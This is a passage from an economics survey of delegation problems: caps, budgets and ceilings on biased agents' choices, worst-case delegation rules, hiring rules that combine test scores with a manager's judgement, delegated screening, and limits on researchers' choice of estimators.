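At b = 1/4, the right-hand side is exactly 2, so with two students both rules achieve half of the surplus. The budget needs ten students to match the other rule at b = 0.1, and 36 at b = 0.05. Knowing that a teacher is mildly lenient therefore helps a good deal in a small class but little in a large one.

Caps and budgets produce large errors in different classes. A cap leaves the bias in every grade below it, and a budget doesn't adjust to how good the class is. Suppose b = 1/4 and four students deserve 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the caps they get 0.35, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, and the total squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.0025 under a budget of 2. If the four instead deserve 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the caps give all of them 0.75 and the error is 0.05, compared with 0.25 under the same budget.

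### A ceiling on the total

A school that knows its teacher is lenient has no reason to stop her from giving a weak class a low total. It can cap the sum of the grades and let her grade freely below that cap, which is roughly what Wellesley did. In *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, Frankel shows that a cap on a weighted average of the actions can be optimal when the biases are constant. More generally, he finds that caps bring the principal close to the first-best when there are many independent decisions.

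The best ceiling equals the average deserved total among the classes in which it binds, by the same logic as the best cap on a single grade. For two students and b = 1/4, the ceiling is about 1.15. The table shows calculations that apply this rule to the uniform example. They are not Frankel's, and most of those for four or more students treat the class total as normally distributed. Separate caps would secure 90% at b = 0.10 and 50% at b = 0.25 in every row.

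| Students | Budget, any bias | Ceiling on the total, b = 0.10 | Ceiling on the total, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 89% | 61% |
| 4 | 75% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 30 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

In a large class, the ceiling is almost the same rule as the budget. The teacher's total bias, Nb, grows in proportion to class size, while chance variation in the total grade the students deserve grows only in proportion to √N. The ceiling therefore nearly always binds, and the school gains almost nothing from knowing b.

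With two students, separate caps are slightly better than the ceiling if the bias b is below 4/27, or about 0.15. The loss per student is b² − (4/3)b³ with the caps and b² − 9b⁴ with the ceiling. The ceiling allows a grade of 1.05 if the other student's grade is low enough, even though such a grade must be inflated because no student deserves more than 1.

This problem disappears if the states are independent and normally distributed. As McGovern and colleagues report, Frankel proved that with quadratic loss the best rule then limits a weighted sum of the actions. If the states also have the same variance and the decisions matter equally, the weights are proportional to the biases. Let bᵢ be the bias in decision i. The principal and the agent disagree about how large Σbᵢaᵢ should be, but they agree about every combination of the actions that the biases leave unchanged, such as the difference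 between two grades when the biases are equal. Because the states are independent and normal with equal variance, the same combinations of the states θᵢ carry no information about Σbᵢθᵢ. A principal who could observe these combinations would still set the same ceiling on Σbᵢaᵢ, so a principal who cannot observe them loses nothing by using it.

Uniformly distributed states do not have this property. If one student deserves a grade 0.9 higher than another's, the higher grade must be at least 0.9, and the two grades must add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. The best limit on the total might therefore depend on how unequal the grades are.

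When the ceiling binds, the agent takes

aᵢ = θᵢ + (1 − k)bᵢ,

where k is the same for every decision, so the ceiling removes the same fraction of each bias. Suppose a manager wants to overinvest by 0.3 in one project and by 0.1 in another. The first project gets three times the weight, and an extra unit there costs her three units on the other. A bias in the opposite direction gets a negative weight. For example, a minister who would overspend on roads and underspend on schools can buy permission for more roads by spending more on schools. Frankel's own applications are political delegation, capital investment, the regulation of monopoly prices, and tariffs.

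Sometimes the total is fixed for other reasons, as when a department has a set sum to divide among several uses. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, lets the principal set a floor or a cap for each use. He finds that the best policy may restrict uses on which the two parties agree. A floor under such a use, for instance, limits how much the agent can divert from it to the use she favours.

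### What a rule can achieve with several decisions

A ceiling, a set of separate caps and a budget are only three of the many possible rules. To compare all of them, Andreas Kleiner represents each rule by a convex function, which, as McGovern and colleagues note, covers rules that use lotteries too. With quadratic loss, an agent cares only about the average actions μ and the total variance τ of whatever the rule gives her. If her ideal actions are y, her payoff is

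−|y|² + (2μ·y − |μ|² − τ).

The part in brackets is linear in y. Let V(y) be its highest value among the options the rule offers. V is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it never exceeds |y|², the value she would get from her ideal actions. Conversely, any convex function that never exceeds |y|² describes a rule that some set of options can implement. The function's slope gives the average actions, and the remaining payoff gives the variance.

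A budget of C for N decisions, for example, corresponds to

V(y) = |y|² − (Σyᵢ − C)²/N.

Under a ceiling, V is the same when Σyᵢ is above C and equals |y|² otherwise. The decisions are separate only if V is a sum of N functions, one for each yᵢ. The principal needs lotteries if the best V requires a positive variance somewhere.

For one decision with a known constant bias b, a capped interval is the best menu, and lotteries do not improve on it, if high states do not become rare too quickly. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state this condition as f′/f > −1/b, where f is the density of the states. With b = 1/4, the density must not fall by a factor of 2.72 or more over any quarter of the scale. If it falls faster, a menu with a gap or a lottery may do better.

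### When the principal does not know how often each state occurs

A firm entering a new market may know that its local manager likes to invest too much, but have no record of how often large investments pay off. In 2026, two groups independently worked out what such a firm should do when it delegates a single decision. The November 2026 version of *Delegation without Priors*, by He and colleagues, combines the two groups' results. In their model, the principal knows the bias b and that the state lies between 0 and 1, and judges a rule by its expected loss in the worst state. He and colleagues call this loss *regret* because it is how much worse the principal does than with full information. The loss with full information is zero, so minimising the worst regret is the same as maximising the worst payoff.

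A fixed menu does little to reduce the worst-case loss. If the menu contains the agent's ideal action for some state, she takes it in that state and the principal loses b². If the principal always takes 1/2 instead, he loses 1/4 in the extreme states. No fixed menu has a worst-case loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. For b up to 1/2, unlimited discretion and the ordinary cap at 1 − b both have a worst-case loss of b².

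The principal can reduce the worst-case loss by drawing the menu at random. In an example from He and colleagues with b = 1/2, the principal fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action does badly in high states and the wide menu does badly in low ones, so mixing them reduces the worst-case loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

The best rule always allows a default action a₀ and excludes the actions just above it, up to 2b − a₀. Beyond this gap, the agent may be able to choose from an interval whose floor and ceiling the principal draws at random. At b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41 and the gap runs up to 0.59. In the lowest state, the agent's ideal action is 0.5, halfway between these two, so she would prefer any action inside the gap to the default.

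Randomness makes it possible to respond to the agent's information without letting her have her way. Let μ(θ) be the average action in state θ and τ(θ) its variance. The principal's loss is R = (μ − θ)² + τ. As long as the average action is below what the agent wants, she is tempted to claim a higher state, and to deter her the variance must rise along with the average:

τ′ = 2(θ + b − μ)μ′.

Substituting this into the derivative of the loss gives R′ = 2bμ′ − 2(μ − θ). The best rule keeps the loss constant over the states in which it responds to the agent, which requires μ′ = (μ − θ)/b. It stops responding at θ = 1 − b, where the agent already wants the highest action the principal would ever want. From there on, the average action stays at 1 − b/2. Solving backward from this point gives

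a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and a worst-case loss of a₀².

No rule has a lower worst-case loss, because there is one distribution of states against which no rule can do better. Under that distribution, for every θ up to 1 − b, the average of the states above θ is exactly θ + b. The action the agent wants at θ is therefore the one the principal would choose if he knew only that the state was above θ, so he gains nothing by moving the cap. For states between 0 and 1 − b, the density falls at the rate 1/b, which is exactly the limit in Ball and Gao's condition for known distributions.

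The guarantee can lead to large losses if the states turn out to be ordinary. The table shows the loss under each rule if the states were uniform, calculated from He and colleagues' formulas.

| Rule | Worst-case loss, b = 0.25 | Loss if uniform, b = 0.25 | Worst-case loss, b = 0.50 | Loss if uniform, b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 1 − b | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Default, gap and random interval | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.166 | 0.146 |

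At b = 0.25, the random rule lowers the worst-case loss by 5% but raises the loss by 36% when the states are uniformly distributed. A principal with even rough evidence that the states are close to uniform should probably keep the cap. The random rule is more useful when the bias is large and the principal doesn't know how the states are distributed.

He and colleagues suggest how a company could apply the rule. Headquarters announces a minimum size for expansion projects, and the manager either keeps the routine investment or applies for more. A lottery then decides whether the application succeeds. They argue that the gap could help explain why firms' investments cluster at very low and fairly high levels, and they compare the procedure with the staged reviews that many companies use. But a real review examines the project's merits, which headquarters cannot do in the model. The fixed costs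 of adjusting capital are also a standard explanation for the clustering.

The gap depends on how little the principal knows about the state. According to He and colleagues, work on principals who know the average state finds that the best rule lets the agent choose from an interval, sometimes with random limits. The best rule depends less on what the principal knows about the agent. If the principal knows only that the agent's bias is upward and at most b, the rule designed for a bias of b remains optimal.

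### Why the case for linking reverses

McGovern and colleagues extend the problem to several decisions. Suppose the teacher has the same known bias for each of N students, and the school knows nothing about the joint distribution of their performances, including how good the students are on average or whether they tend to do well or badly together. The school then gets the best guarantee by applying the one-decision rule to each student separately, so that no student's grade depends on what the teacher reports about another.

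The proof uses a class in which all the students perform alike, at a level drawn from the worst distribution for a single decision. Any rule that links the grades can be turned into a rule for a single decision by picking one of the N students at random and giving him the grade he would get under the linked rule. The teacher still has no reason to lie, and the school's expected loss equals the average loss per student under the linked rule. The linked rule therefore cannot do better than the best rule for a single decision.

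Budgets and rankings do badly in such a class. If every student deserves a 1, the school loses 1/4 per student under a budget that fixes the average at 1/2, whatever the class size. Under the ranking list designed for uniform performances, it loses 0.28 per student in a class of two and close to 1/3 in a large class. With b = 1/4, the loss under separate delegation is never more than about 0.06.

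Linking restrains the agent by using what the principal knows about the group. If students' performances are independent and the school knows their average, it can predict the total for a large class quite accurately, and a teacher whose grades add up to much more than that must be inflating them. A school that cannot predict the total has nothing to compare her grades with. Adding students does not help, because the school is uncertain about something they may all have in common. Even if it knows that the performances are independent, it still has to know their average.

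The result requires the decisions to be quite similar. They may differ by a relabelling of the states and a rescaling of both parties' ideal actions, and the bias may be upward in one decision and downward in another. But if the principal's ideal action is the state itself and the biases are constant, the biases must all be the same size. If a manager overinvests by 0.1 in one market and by 0.3 in another, the proof no longer applies, and McGovern and colleagues say that linking might then help. They also point to an earlier result from a setting where payments are possible. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2017 that a seller of several goods who knows the distribution of values for each good, but not how the values are related, gets the best guarantee by pricing the goods separately.

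A principal who knows neither the frequencies nor any limit on the agent's bias b has no useful rule. When b is 1 or more, the agent's lowest ideal action is at least as high as the principal's highest. McGovern and colleagues show that the principal should then fix the action at 1/2 whatever the agent reports. A principal who cannot rule out such a bias cannot guarantee himself a better result, whether he faces one decision or many.

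### When the agent must first learn the facts

A teacher knows how good an essay is only after reading it. Frankel assumes she already has this information and studies only how she uses it. Ball and Gao study an agent who starts out knowing only what the principal knows. After seeing the menu, she chooses how much effort to spend, which determines the probability that she learns the state. She weighs more effort against what she gains from being informed, so the principal can make her work harder by lowering her payoff when she has learned nothing.

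A gap in the menu gives the agent more reason to learn the state. Suppose states are uniform and b = 0.1. A teacher who has not read the essay would like to give 0.6, her ideal grade for an average student. With a cap of 0.9 and no gap, her expected loss is 0.083 if she doesn't read the essay and 0.003 if she does. If the school removes the grades between 0.5 and 0.7, her loss without reading rises to 0.093. Her loss after reading hardly changes, because she would give few students a grade in that range. Her gain from reading the essay therefore rises by about 12%.

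The gap also improves what she does when she has learned nothing. Grades of 0.5 and 0.7 are then equally good for her, and if she breaks ties in the school's favour she gives 0.5, the grade the school would have chosen. If she used to learn the state half the time and her effort is proportional to her gain, she now learns it 56% of the time. The school's expected loss falls from 0.051 to 0.042, although with a fully informed teacher the school would do slightly better without the gap.

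A principal may therefore prefer an agent with a small bias to one with none. To motivate an unbiased teacher to assess students, the school would have to remove the grades around 0.5, the grade that the school itself prefers for a student nobody has assessed. Any other grade she gave such a student would be bad for the school as well as for her. With a slightly lenient teacher, the school can remove the grade she prefers for an unassessed student and keep the one it prefers. Ball and Gao prove that this benefit outweighs the harm from the bias for a range of effort costs, but not for all of them.

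They also show that a gap is optimal whenever the bias is small enough. If the bias is large, the cap may already exclude the action the agent would choose without learning the state, and the best menu can be an interval with no gap. When learning is very expensive, the principal may want to add a single action so high that both parties consider it excessive in every state. The agent takes this action only after learning that the state is very high, so having it available gives her another reason to learn the state.

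These results concern one decision, a known bias and a known distribution. Some of the logic carries over to rankings. A teacher whose ideal grade is rθ + b gains r times as much from a correct ranking as the school does. With r = 1/2, she would rank the students honestly given what she knows, but she would have only half as much to gain as the school from reading their essays. Different types of teacher would then put in different amounts of effort, so they would no longer all behave the same way. If the school must allow for teachers who barely care about the order, the worst type reads nothing, and no rule guarantees the school a better result than ignoring her.

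The table matches each state of knowledge to a rule, assuming quadratic loss in every row after the first.

| Known about the agent | Known about the states | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers higher actions in higher states | Joint distribution | Ranking or quota |
| Her bias is constant, but of any size and direction | Their average; independence makes the rule valuable | Budget |
| Her constant bias | Joint distribution | A cap for one decision; for several, a ceiling on a weighted average (exactly optimal if the states are independent and normal) |
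| Her constant bias, the same for every decision | Only their range | A default, a gap and a random interval, separately for each decision |
| Her small constant bias, and that she must pay to learn the state | Distribution, for one decision | A cap, and a gap around her uninformed favourite |
| No limit on her bias | Only their range | Ignore the agent |

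## Hiring with test scores and a manager's judgement

In the problems so far, only the agent had evidence about individual cases, but employers often have some too. A firm can test every applicant, while a hiring manager interviews them and forms impressions that nobody else can check. Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, asks how the firm should combine the test scores with the manager's impressions when she likes some applicants for reasons the firm doesn't share.

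The firm hires a fixed share of a large pool. A manager who overrates everyone by the same amount does no harm, because she cannot hire more people. Bias does harm when it varies from one applicant to the next, as when she favours people who seem friendly. Frankel's earlier theorem does not cover this kind of favouritism, and a limit on the number of hires does not restrain it.

### Why the contract comes down to acceptance rates

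Each applicant has a quality Q, which nobody observes directly, and a test result T, which both parties see. The manager also has a private impression S and a private bias B. The firm wants the average Q of its hires to be as high as possible, and the manager wants the same for Q + B. Her overall rating of an applicant is therefore

U = E[Q | T, S] + B.

The firm could ask the manager to report her impressions and biases separately, but she would report whatever got her favourites hired. Among applicants with the same test result, she will always take those with the highest U. If two of them have the same U, no contract can make her treat them differently, even if one is excellent and the other is only charming. The firm can control only how many people she hires at each test result. A contract is therefore a schedule of acceptance rates, one for each test result, or a menu of such schedules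 if the firm is unsure what kind of manager it has.

This assumes that, at any given test result, a higher rating means higher quality on average. The assumption can fail if the highest ratings mostly reflect favouritism, and the firm may then want a lottery among some applicants. In a draft of the article, Frankel (2019) shows that the assumption holds whenever the bias is independent of the impression and normally distributed. Even when it fails, the firm needs lotteries at no more than one test result.

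### The best rates for a known manager

If the weakest person hired with a high score is better than the weakest hired with a low score, the firm should hire more high scorers and fewer low scorers. At the best acceptance rates, the weakest person hired has the same expected quality at every score.

*Supplement to "Selecting Applicants"* (Frankel 2021) has an example in which the firm hires a third of its applicants. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The test result is quality plus noise with variance 4, and the manager's impression is quality plus noise with variance 1. Her bias also has variance 1.

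Given the test alone, expected quality is T/5. At any one score, the manager's ratings vary around T/5 for two reasons: her information contributes a variance of 16/45 and her bias a variance of 1. Only 16/61 of any difference between her ratings therefore reflects quality, and the firm should estimate quality as

T/5 + (16/61)(U − T/5) = (9T + 16U)/61.

It should hire the third of applicants for whom this estimate is highest. The resulting acceptance rate is Φ(0.655T − 0.764), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table compares this schedule with hiring on the test alone and with letting the manager choose freely.

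| Test score | Test alone | Manager chooses freely | Best acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 21% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 32% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 45% | 71% |
| 4 | 100% | 59% | 97% |
| Average quality of hires | 0.488 | 0.486 | 0.591 |

The two extreme policies are about equally good, and the best schedule is clearly better than either. An unbiased manager with the same information would reach 0.813, so the best schedule gives the firm about a third of what it could gain from the manager's judgement.

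### A floor on the average score

The firm can get the same result with a single rule that lets the manager hire anyone, provided that the average test score of her hires meets a minimum, which is 2.01 in the example. The average would be 0.87 if she chose freely and 2.44 if hiring were based on the test alone.

When the floor binds, the manager values each extra test point because it lets her hire someone else with a lower score. If a point is worth λ units of her rating, she hires the applicants with the highest U + λT. The firm wants those with the highest 16U + 9T, which gives the same ranking when λ is 9/16. A floor of 2.01 makes λ equal to 9/16.

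Suppose that she must hire two of the following four people, and that the floor is 2.

| Applicant | Test score | Manager's rating | Firm's estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| D | 0 | 2.5 | 0.66 |

Without the floor, the manager would hire C and D, while hiring on test scores alone would give A and B. With the floor, she can keep D, her favourite, only by pairing D with A, which is also the pair the firm would choose. The rule resembles a budget, except that it restricts the total of something the firm can observe.

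A floor on the raw score works here because the rating the firm requires falls by the same amount for each extra point of score. Otherwise, the firm has to convert test results into points, giving more points to results at which it would accept a lower rating. The firm also needs to know how informative the test is, how quality varies in the pool, and how informed and biased the manager is, and it must commit to accepting her choices.

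The exact result assumes an unlimited pool, but simulations in the supplement show that the rule also works in small ones. When the manager hires 4 people out of 12, a floor that adjusts to the scores in the pool achieves 72% of the possible gain over the test alone. With 32 hires out of 96, it achieves 96%. A floor fixed in advance achieves 32% in the smaller pool and 77% in the larger, partly because no group of four applicants meets it in about 38% of pools of 12. Dividing applicants into bands by score and setting a number of hires for each band achieves 59% and 85% with the best choice of bands.

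The firm can do better still if it can hide the test results from the manager. It asks her to report her impression of every applicant, then checks how much the reports vary and how closely they correlate with the hidden scores. In a large pool, any lie that preserves the variation weakens the correlation. If either figure differs from what the firm expects, it hires at random, which the manager likes less than telling the truth. When the firm knows her type, it can make full use of her information this way.

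### When the firm does not know the manager

The best floor rises with the manager's bias and falls with the quality of her information. These figures are calculated from Frankel's model, with only the bias in the example varied. Hiring on the test alone gives 0.49 in every row.

| Variance of bias | Average score if she chooses freely | Quality if she chooses freely | Best floor | Quality with that floor |
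|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 2.01 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 2.28 | 0.52 |

Frankel handles a manager of unknown type by reducing the problem to a single decision. Let τ be the average score of the people hired, and let ζ be how highly the manager rates them relative to others with the same scores, measured in standard deviations. In the example, the firm's payoff is τ/5 + σ_P ζ and the manager's is τ/5 + σ_A ζ, where σ_P is always smaller than σ_A. When the manager chooses as well as she can, a higher τ means a lower ζ, so every manager wants a lower average score than the firm does. The natural remedy is a one-sided limit on the average score, as with a teacher who is known to be lenient.

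Unlike the max-min principal of aligned delegation, this firm needs a probability distribution over managers. Let H be the distribution of σ_A and h its density, and let σ̂ be the average σ_P among managers with a given σ_A. A floor is optimal if σ_A lies in a bounded range, h and σ̂ are continuous, and

H(σ_A) + (σ_A − σ̂(σ_A)) h(σ_A)

never falls as σ_A rises. The result also depends on the normal distributions of the example.

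A manager may want to hire low scorers because she is well informed, which the firm would welcome, or because she is biased. If the firm knows how informed she is and is unsure only about her bias, it should hold every manager to the same average score, whatever her bias, and the condition above is not needed. Suppose the variance of her bias is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4. The best single floor on the average score is then 2.00, and the expected quality is 0.60, compared with 0.61 if the firm knew the variance. If the firm is unsure how much she knows, it may set a lower floor, which poorly informed managers will choose to exceed. The firm will then be tempted to demand even higher scores from them, so it must commit not to do so.

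Some biases don't affect who is hired once the firm fixes the acceptance rate for each test score. Suppose the test measures technical skill, the interview reveals only social skill, and the manager overrates the importance of social skill. She still ranks applicants with the same score as the firm would. With the acceptance rates fixed, she therefore makes the choices the firm would make, however much she overrates social skill, so fixing the rates is a case of aligned delegation. The same is true if she underrates social skill, but she would then want to hire too many high scorers, so the firm would have to fix the average score of the people hired instead of only setting a minimum for that average.

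### What happened when managers overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of those whose jobs had ended left within 99 days, and the firms paid for training that often took several weeks.

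The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. They estimate in their 2017 revision that testing lengthened job tenure by just over 25%, or by about 14% when they count only jobs that had already ended.

They then looked at *exceptions*, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The hires of managers who made more exceptions left sooner. Those managers should have made better hires if managers overruled the test only when they knew better. The estimates imply that tenure would be about 15% longer in a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions than in one whose managers were all at the 90th.

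Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers in the six firms that supplied data on output per hour. A more serious problem is that the data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. But the pattern persists in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

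In the table of biases above, the manager with a variance of 4 hires more low scorers than the one with a variance of 0.25, and her hires are much worse. A researcher comparing the two would find that exceptions go with bad hires, but this does not show that firms should ban exceptions. A ban would raise the quality of her hires from 0.28 to 0.49 but lower the quality of the other manager's from 0.68 to 0.49. A firm with equal numbers of both kinds of manager would gain about 0.01 on average from a ban and about 0.12 from a floor of 2.00.

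Comparing individual applicants is more useful for setting limits. Some applicants whom managers passed over later got jobs at the same firms. Among them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer, and yellow applicants about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them, which suggests that managers were hiring too many reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise, so the evidence against hiring yellows ahead of greens is weak.

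Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, rather than ban them. But they warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of good ones. They also note that judgement may matter more in skilled jobs. Frankel's contract is one way to set such a limit. With two test results, a floor on the average score is the same as a cap on the number of hires from the lower group. With three, the firm could assign points to each colour and let the manager offset a red hire with extra green ones.

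To set the floor, a firm could first let managers choose freely and record the average test score and average later performance of each manager's hires. In Frankel's model, those two averages are enough to calculate the best floor for each manager. But a manager who expected this might change her choices to get a lower floor. The firm could avoid this by pooling data from many managers, or by trying several floors and comparing the results.

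### Restricting someone who designs the screening

Frankel's manager chooses among applicants but has no say in how the firm tests them. In Malladi's *Delegated Costly Screening* (2021), the agent also designs the test. In one example, a local official offers $70 a week to anyone who meets the basic requirements for a benefit, and $300 to those who also do menial work. The work is meant to separate applicants in need from those who are better off. A policymaker can restrict the amounts the official offers, but she can't see who did the work. Both dislike paying the wrong amounts and burdening applicants, though they may weigh these differently. Each judges a scheme by its worst case.

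Malladi proposes a floor equal to the lowest amount the policymaker would offer if she designed the scheme herself. She can set it without knowing what amounts the official thinks are right, and whatever his views, it never leaves her worse off than full delegation. It may not help her, though, because it has no effect on an official who already gives more than the floor without requiring work.

The floor is most useful when the official cares more than the policymaker does about paying the right amounts. Suppose that needy applicants should get 1 and better-off ones 0, and that deterring the better-off from claiming the higher payment takes work equal to the difference between the two payments. Each party's loss is α times the squared error plus (1 − α) times the work. With α = 2/3, the policymaker would offer 0.46 without work and 0.75 with it. With α = 0.9, the official would offer 0.28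 and 0.94. A floor of 0.46 makes him raise the lower payment, and his worst case is then the overpaid better-off applicant. Because he judges a scheme by its worst case, many payments to the needy are now equally good to him, including the policymaker's 0.75. Malladi assumes that he picks the one she prefers. If he still offered 0.94 for work, her worst-case loss would be 0.16, compared with 0.14 under her ideal scheme and 0.22 with no floor.

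If the official cares more about sparing applicants the work, he gives too much away freely and the floor does not constrain him. No other single interval of permitted amounts helps the policymaker. Removing amounts from the middle of the range sometimes helps, but any gap that helps with one such official makes her worse off with another. Malladi therefore advises policymakers to encourage officials to worry about errors, even if the policymakers also care about the burden on applicants.

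The floor is also safe when both parties minimise expected losses, if the losses from errors are strictly convex and those from screening are linear. But it can do harm if the official buys information about applicants instead of having them prove their need. In one of Malladi's examples, the floor makes a cheap test useless to the official, who switches to one that costs the policymaker twice as much.

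Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, let the principal restrict whole menus of contracts instead of single amounts. The delegate has private information and offers a menu to a third party, such as a supplier who knows her own costs. Thereze and Vaidya characterise every outcome the principal can bring about this way. The delegate must be willing to take part and choose the intended menu, given what he expects of the supplier. The supplier must be willing to take part and choose the intended contract whatever the delegate's information turns out to be.

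The condition on the supplier is stricter because the menu can reveal what the delegate knows. A principal who dealt with both parties directly could keep this from the supplier, and would only need her to be willing on average. Delegating leaves the principal worse off only when this difference matters. For example, if two people jointly own an asset in similar enough shares, a central mechanism can always pass it to the one who values it more. If one owner has to make the offer to the other, no restriction on the offers can guarantee this without outside money, whatever the shares.

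In the procurement example, a division knows how useful a purchase is but spends too freely. If the usefulness has a monotone hazard rate and the disagreement doesn't shrink as usefulness rises, the organisation should let the division offer any menu it likes below a cap on expected spending. For example, if the usefulness of each unit is uniform between 0 and 1, and the organisation values it at 80% of what the division does, the cap should allow the menu that a division with a usefulness of 2/3 likes best. Divisions with a higher usefulness all have to use that menu, and the average value of a unit to the organisation across these divisions is also 2/3. The best cap on a lenient teacher's grade follows the same logic.

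## Restricting the statistical methods a researcher may use

Journals and drug regulators rely on researchers to analyse experiments. A researcher usually knows more than they do about which statistical method suits her data, but she may also want a particular answer, for instance because large effects are easier to publish. In *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, Spiess (2025) treats this as a delegation problem, with the journal as principal and the researcher as agent. The researcher chooses an *estimator*, a rule that turns the data into an estimate. Since the rule must give an answer for every data set the experiment might produce, choosing it amounts to making many decisions at once.

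### What the researcher can adjust

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person in an experiment is offered job training. The effect of the offer on one person is what he would earn with it minus what he would earn without it. The researcher wants to estimate the average effect, but she sees only one of the two amounts for each person.

She could compare the average earnings of the two groups, but one group may happen to contain more people who were already earning well. A *covariate adjustment* corrects for such differences using what she knows about each person, such as age and past earnings. A good adjustment makes the estimate more precise. However, a researcher can also push the estimate in the direction she wants by trying several adjustments and reporting the one she likes best. A journal could prevent this by banning adjustments, but it would lose the benefit of her expertise.

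### Why fixing the bias aligns researchers

The *bias of an estimator* is the average estimate, over all the ways the coins might fall, minus the true effect. (It is a property of the method, unlike the agent's bias in earlier sections, which is a property of her preferences.) Suppose that the researcher wants her estimate τ̂ to be close to some target t. Her expected squared error is

E(τ̂ − t)² = Var(τ̂) + (E[τ̂] − t)².

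The journal's loss has the same form, with the true effect τ in place of t. Suppose the true effect is $110 and the researcher would like to report $500. If she could use any estimator, she would pick one that gives $500 whatever the data. If the journal accepts only unbiased estimators, E[τ̂] is $110 and the last term is 390², whichever one she picks. She can then reduce her loss only by reducing the variance, which also reduces the journal's loss. The same holds for any target, including one that depends on the true effect, such as $50 above it.

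In a working paper first released in 2017, Spiess proves that fixing the bias is also max-min optimal when the target could be anything. If the journal has good evidence about the likely effect, it can set a nonzero bias by requiring estimates that lean towards that value by a fixed amount. With little evidence, a bias close to zero is the natural choice.

The restriction can make an honest researcher's estimate less accurate. Suppose she has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of $70, and she knew beforehand that the effect was about $100, give or take $70. Averaging her estimate with $100 would halve the expected squared error. But if a journal lets her choose the value to average with, it cannot tell whether she chose the value she believes or one, such as $500, that moves the estimate toward the result she wants.

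### How the proof uses Frankel's theorem

Spiess compares his rule to a budget for grades. Each possible data set is like a student, the estimate for that data set is like the student's grade, and the researcher's beliefs about people's earnings are like the students' performance. When the journal fixes the bias, it fixes an average of the estimates, weighted by how likely each data set is.

The journal does not know what people would earn with and without the offer, so it needs many such budgets, each fixing the average estimate for one possible combination of these amounts. Each data set counts towards several of these averages. With two people and two possible levels of earnings, there are 16 possible data sets, so an estimator is a list of 16 numbers. If the estimator must be unbiased, the researcher can freely choose only seven of them. Spiess also has to extend Frankel's proof, because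 the weight that each side gives to a data set depends on the researcher's private beliefs. The extended proof assumes that earnings can take only finitely many values.

### Researchers with other goals

The alignment result depends on squared error, although Spiess shows that in large samples it extends to researchers who want a small standard error and, when the effect is close to the value they are testing against, to those who want a low p-value. It fails for a researcher who hopes to find no difference. Researchers often hope for this, for example when they check that two groups did not differ before the experiment. Such a researcher would prefer a noisy estimate, since noise makes a real difference harder to detect, and requiring an unbiased estimator does not stop her from choosing the least precise one.

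The journal may also want more than an accurate estimate. Andrews and Shapiro (2020) model an analyst whose readers have different beliefs and objectives and may act differently on the same report. They find settings in which the best rules differ greatly from those of the classical model, where the estimate directly determines the payoff.

### Unbiased estimators and sample splitting

To apply the rule, a journal needs some way to recognise an unbiased estimator. Spiess gives the example of a worker who would earn $1,190 with the offer of training and $1,080 without it. If a fair coin decides whether he gets the offer, the researcher can estimate its effect by doubling the worker's earnings and making the result negative if he didn't get it. The estimate is either $2,380 or −$2,160. These average to the true effect of $110, but the standard error is $2,270.

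If she first subtracts a guess of $1,100 from his earnings, the estimate becomes either $180 or $40. The average is still $110, and the standard error falls to $70. A poor guess of $500 would give $1,380 or −$1,160, which also average $110, but with a standard error of $1,270. The guess affects only the precision, because she is equally likely to add twice the guess to the estimate or subtract twice the guess from it.

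This works only if the guess does not depend on the worker's own earnings or on how his coin fell. If she used his actual earnings as the guess, the estimate would always be zero. She can use his age and past earnings, and everything she knows about the other people in the experiment. For n people, the estimator is

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ ±2(yᵢ − gᵢ),

where yᵢ is person i's earnings, gᵢ is the guess, and the sign is plus for people with the offer. Spiess proves that every unbiased estimator can be written this way, with each gᵢ based on data that leave out person i's outcome and assignment. If the experiment fixes the number of offers in advance, the other people's assignments reveal the missing one, so the researcher has to leave out two people at a time.

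Ordinary linear regression generally fails this test, because each person's outcome affects the adjustment applied to it. The resulting bias disappears in large samples if the regression lets the covariates have different effects in the two groups. A strict journal would therefore have to reject a very common method even when its bias is small.

The ideal guess is halfway between the two amounts a person might earn. For this worker it is $1,135, which would give an estimate of exactly $110 either way. Finding a good adjustment therefore largely means predicting outcomes for people whose data the researcher has set aside, a task well suited to machine learning. But the best prediction is not always the best adjustment. The 2018 version of the working paper corrects an earlier claim that it was, and adds a condition on the researcher's beliefs.

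### Plans that allow a search

A *pre-analysis plan* commits researchers to a method before they see the results. Many plans name one simple regression, which rules out any search for a better one. Spiess describes two kinds of plan that allow such a search without biasing the estimate.

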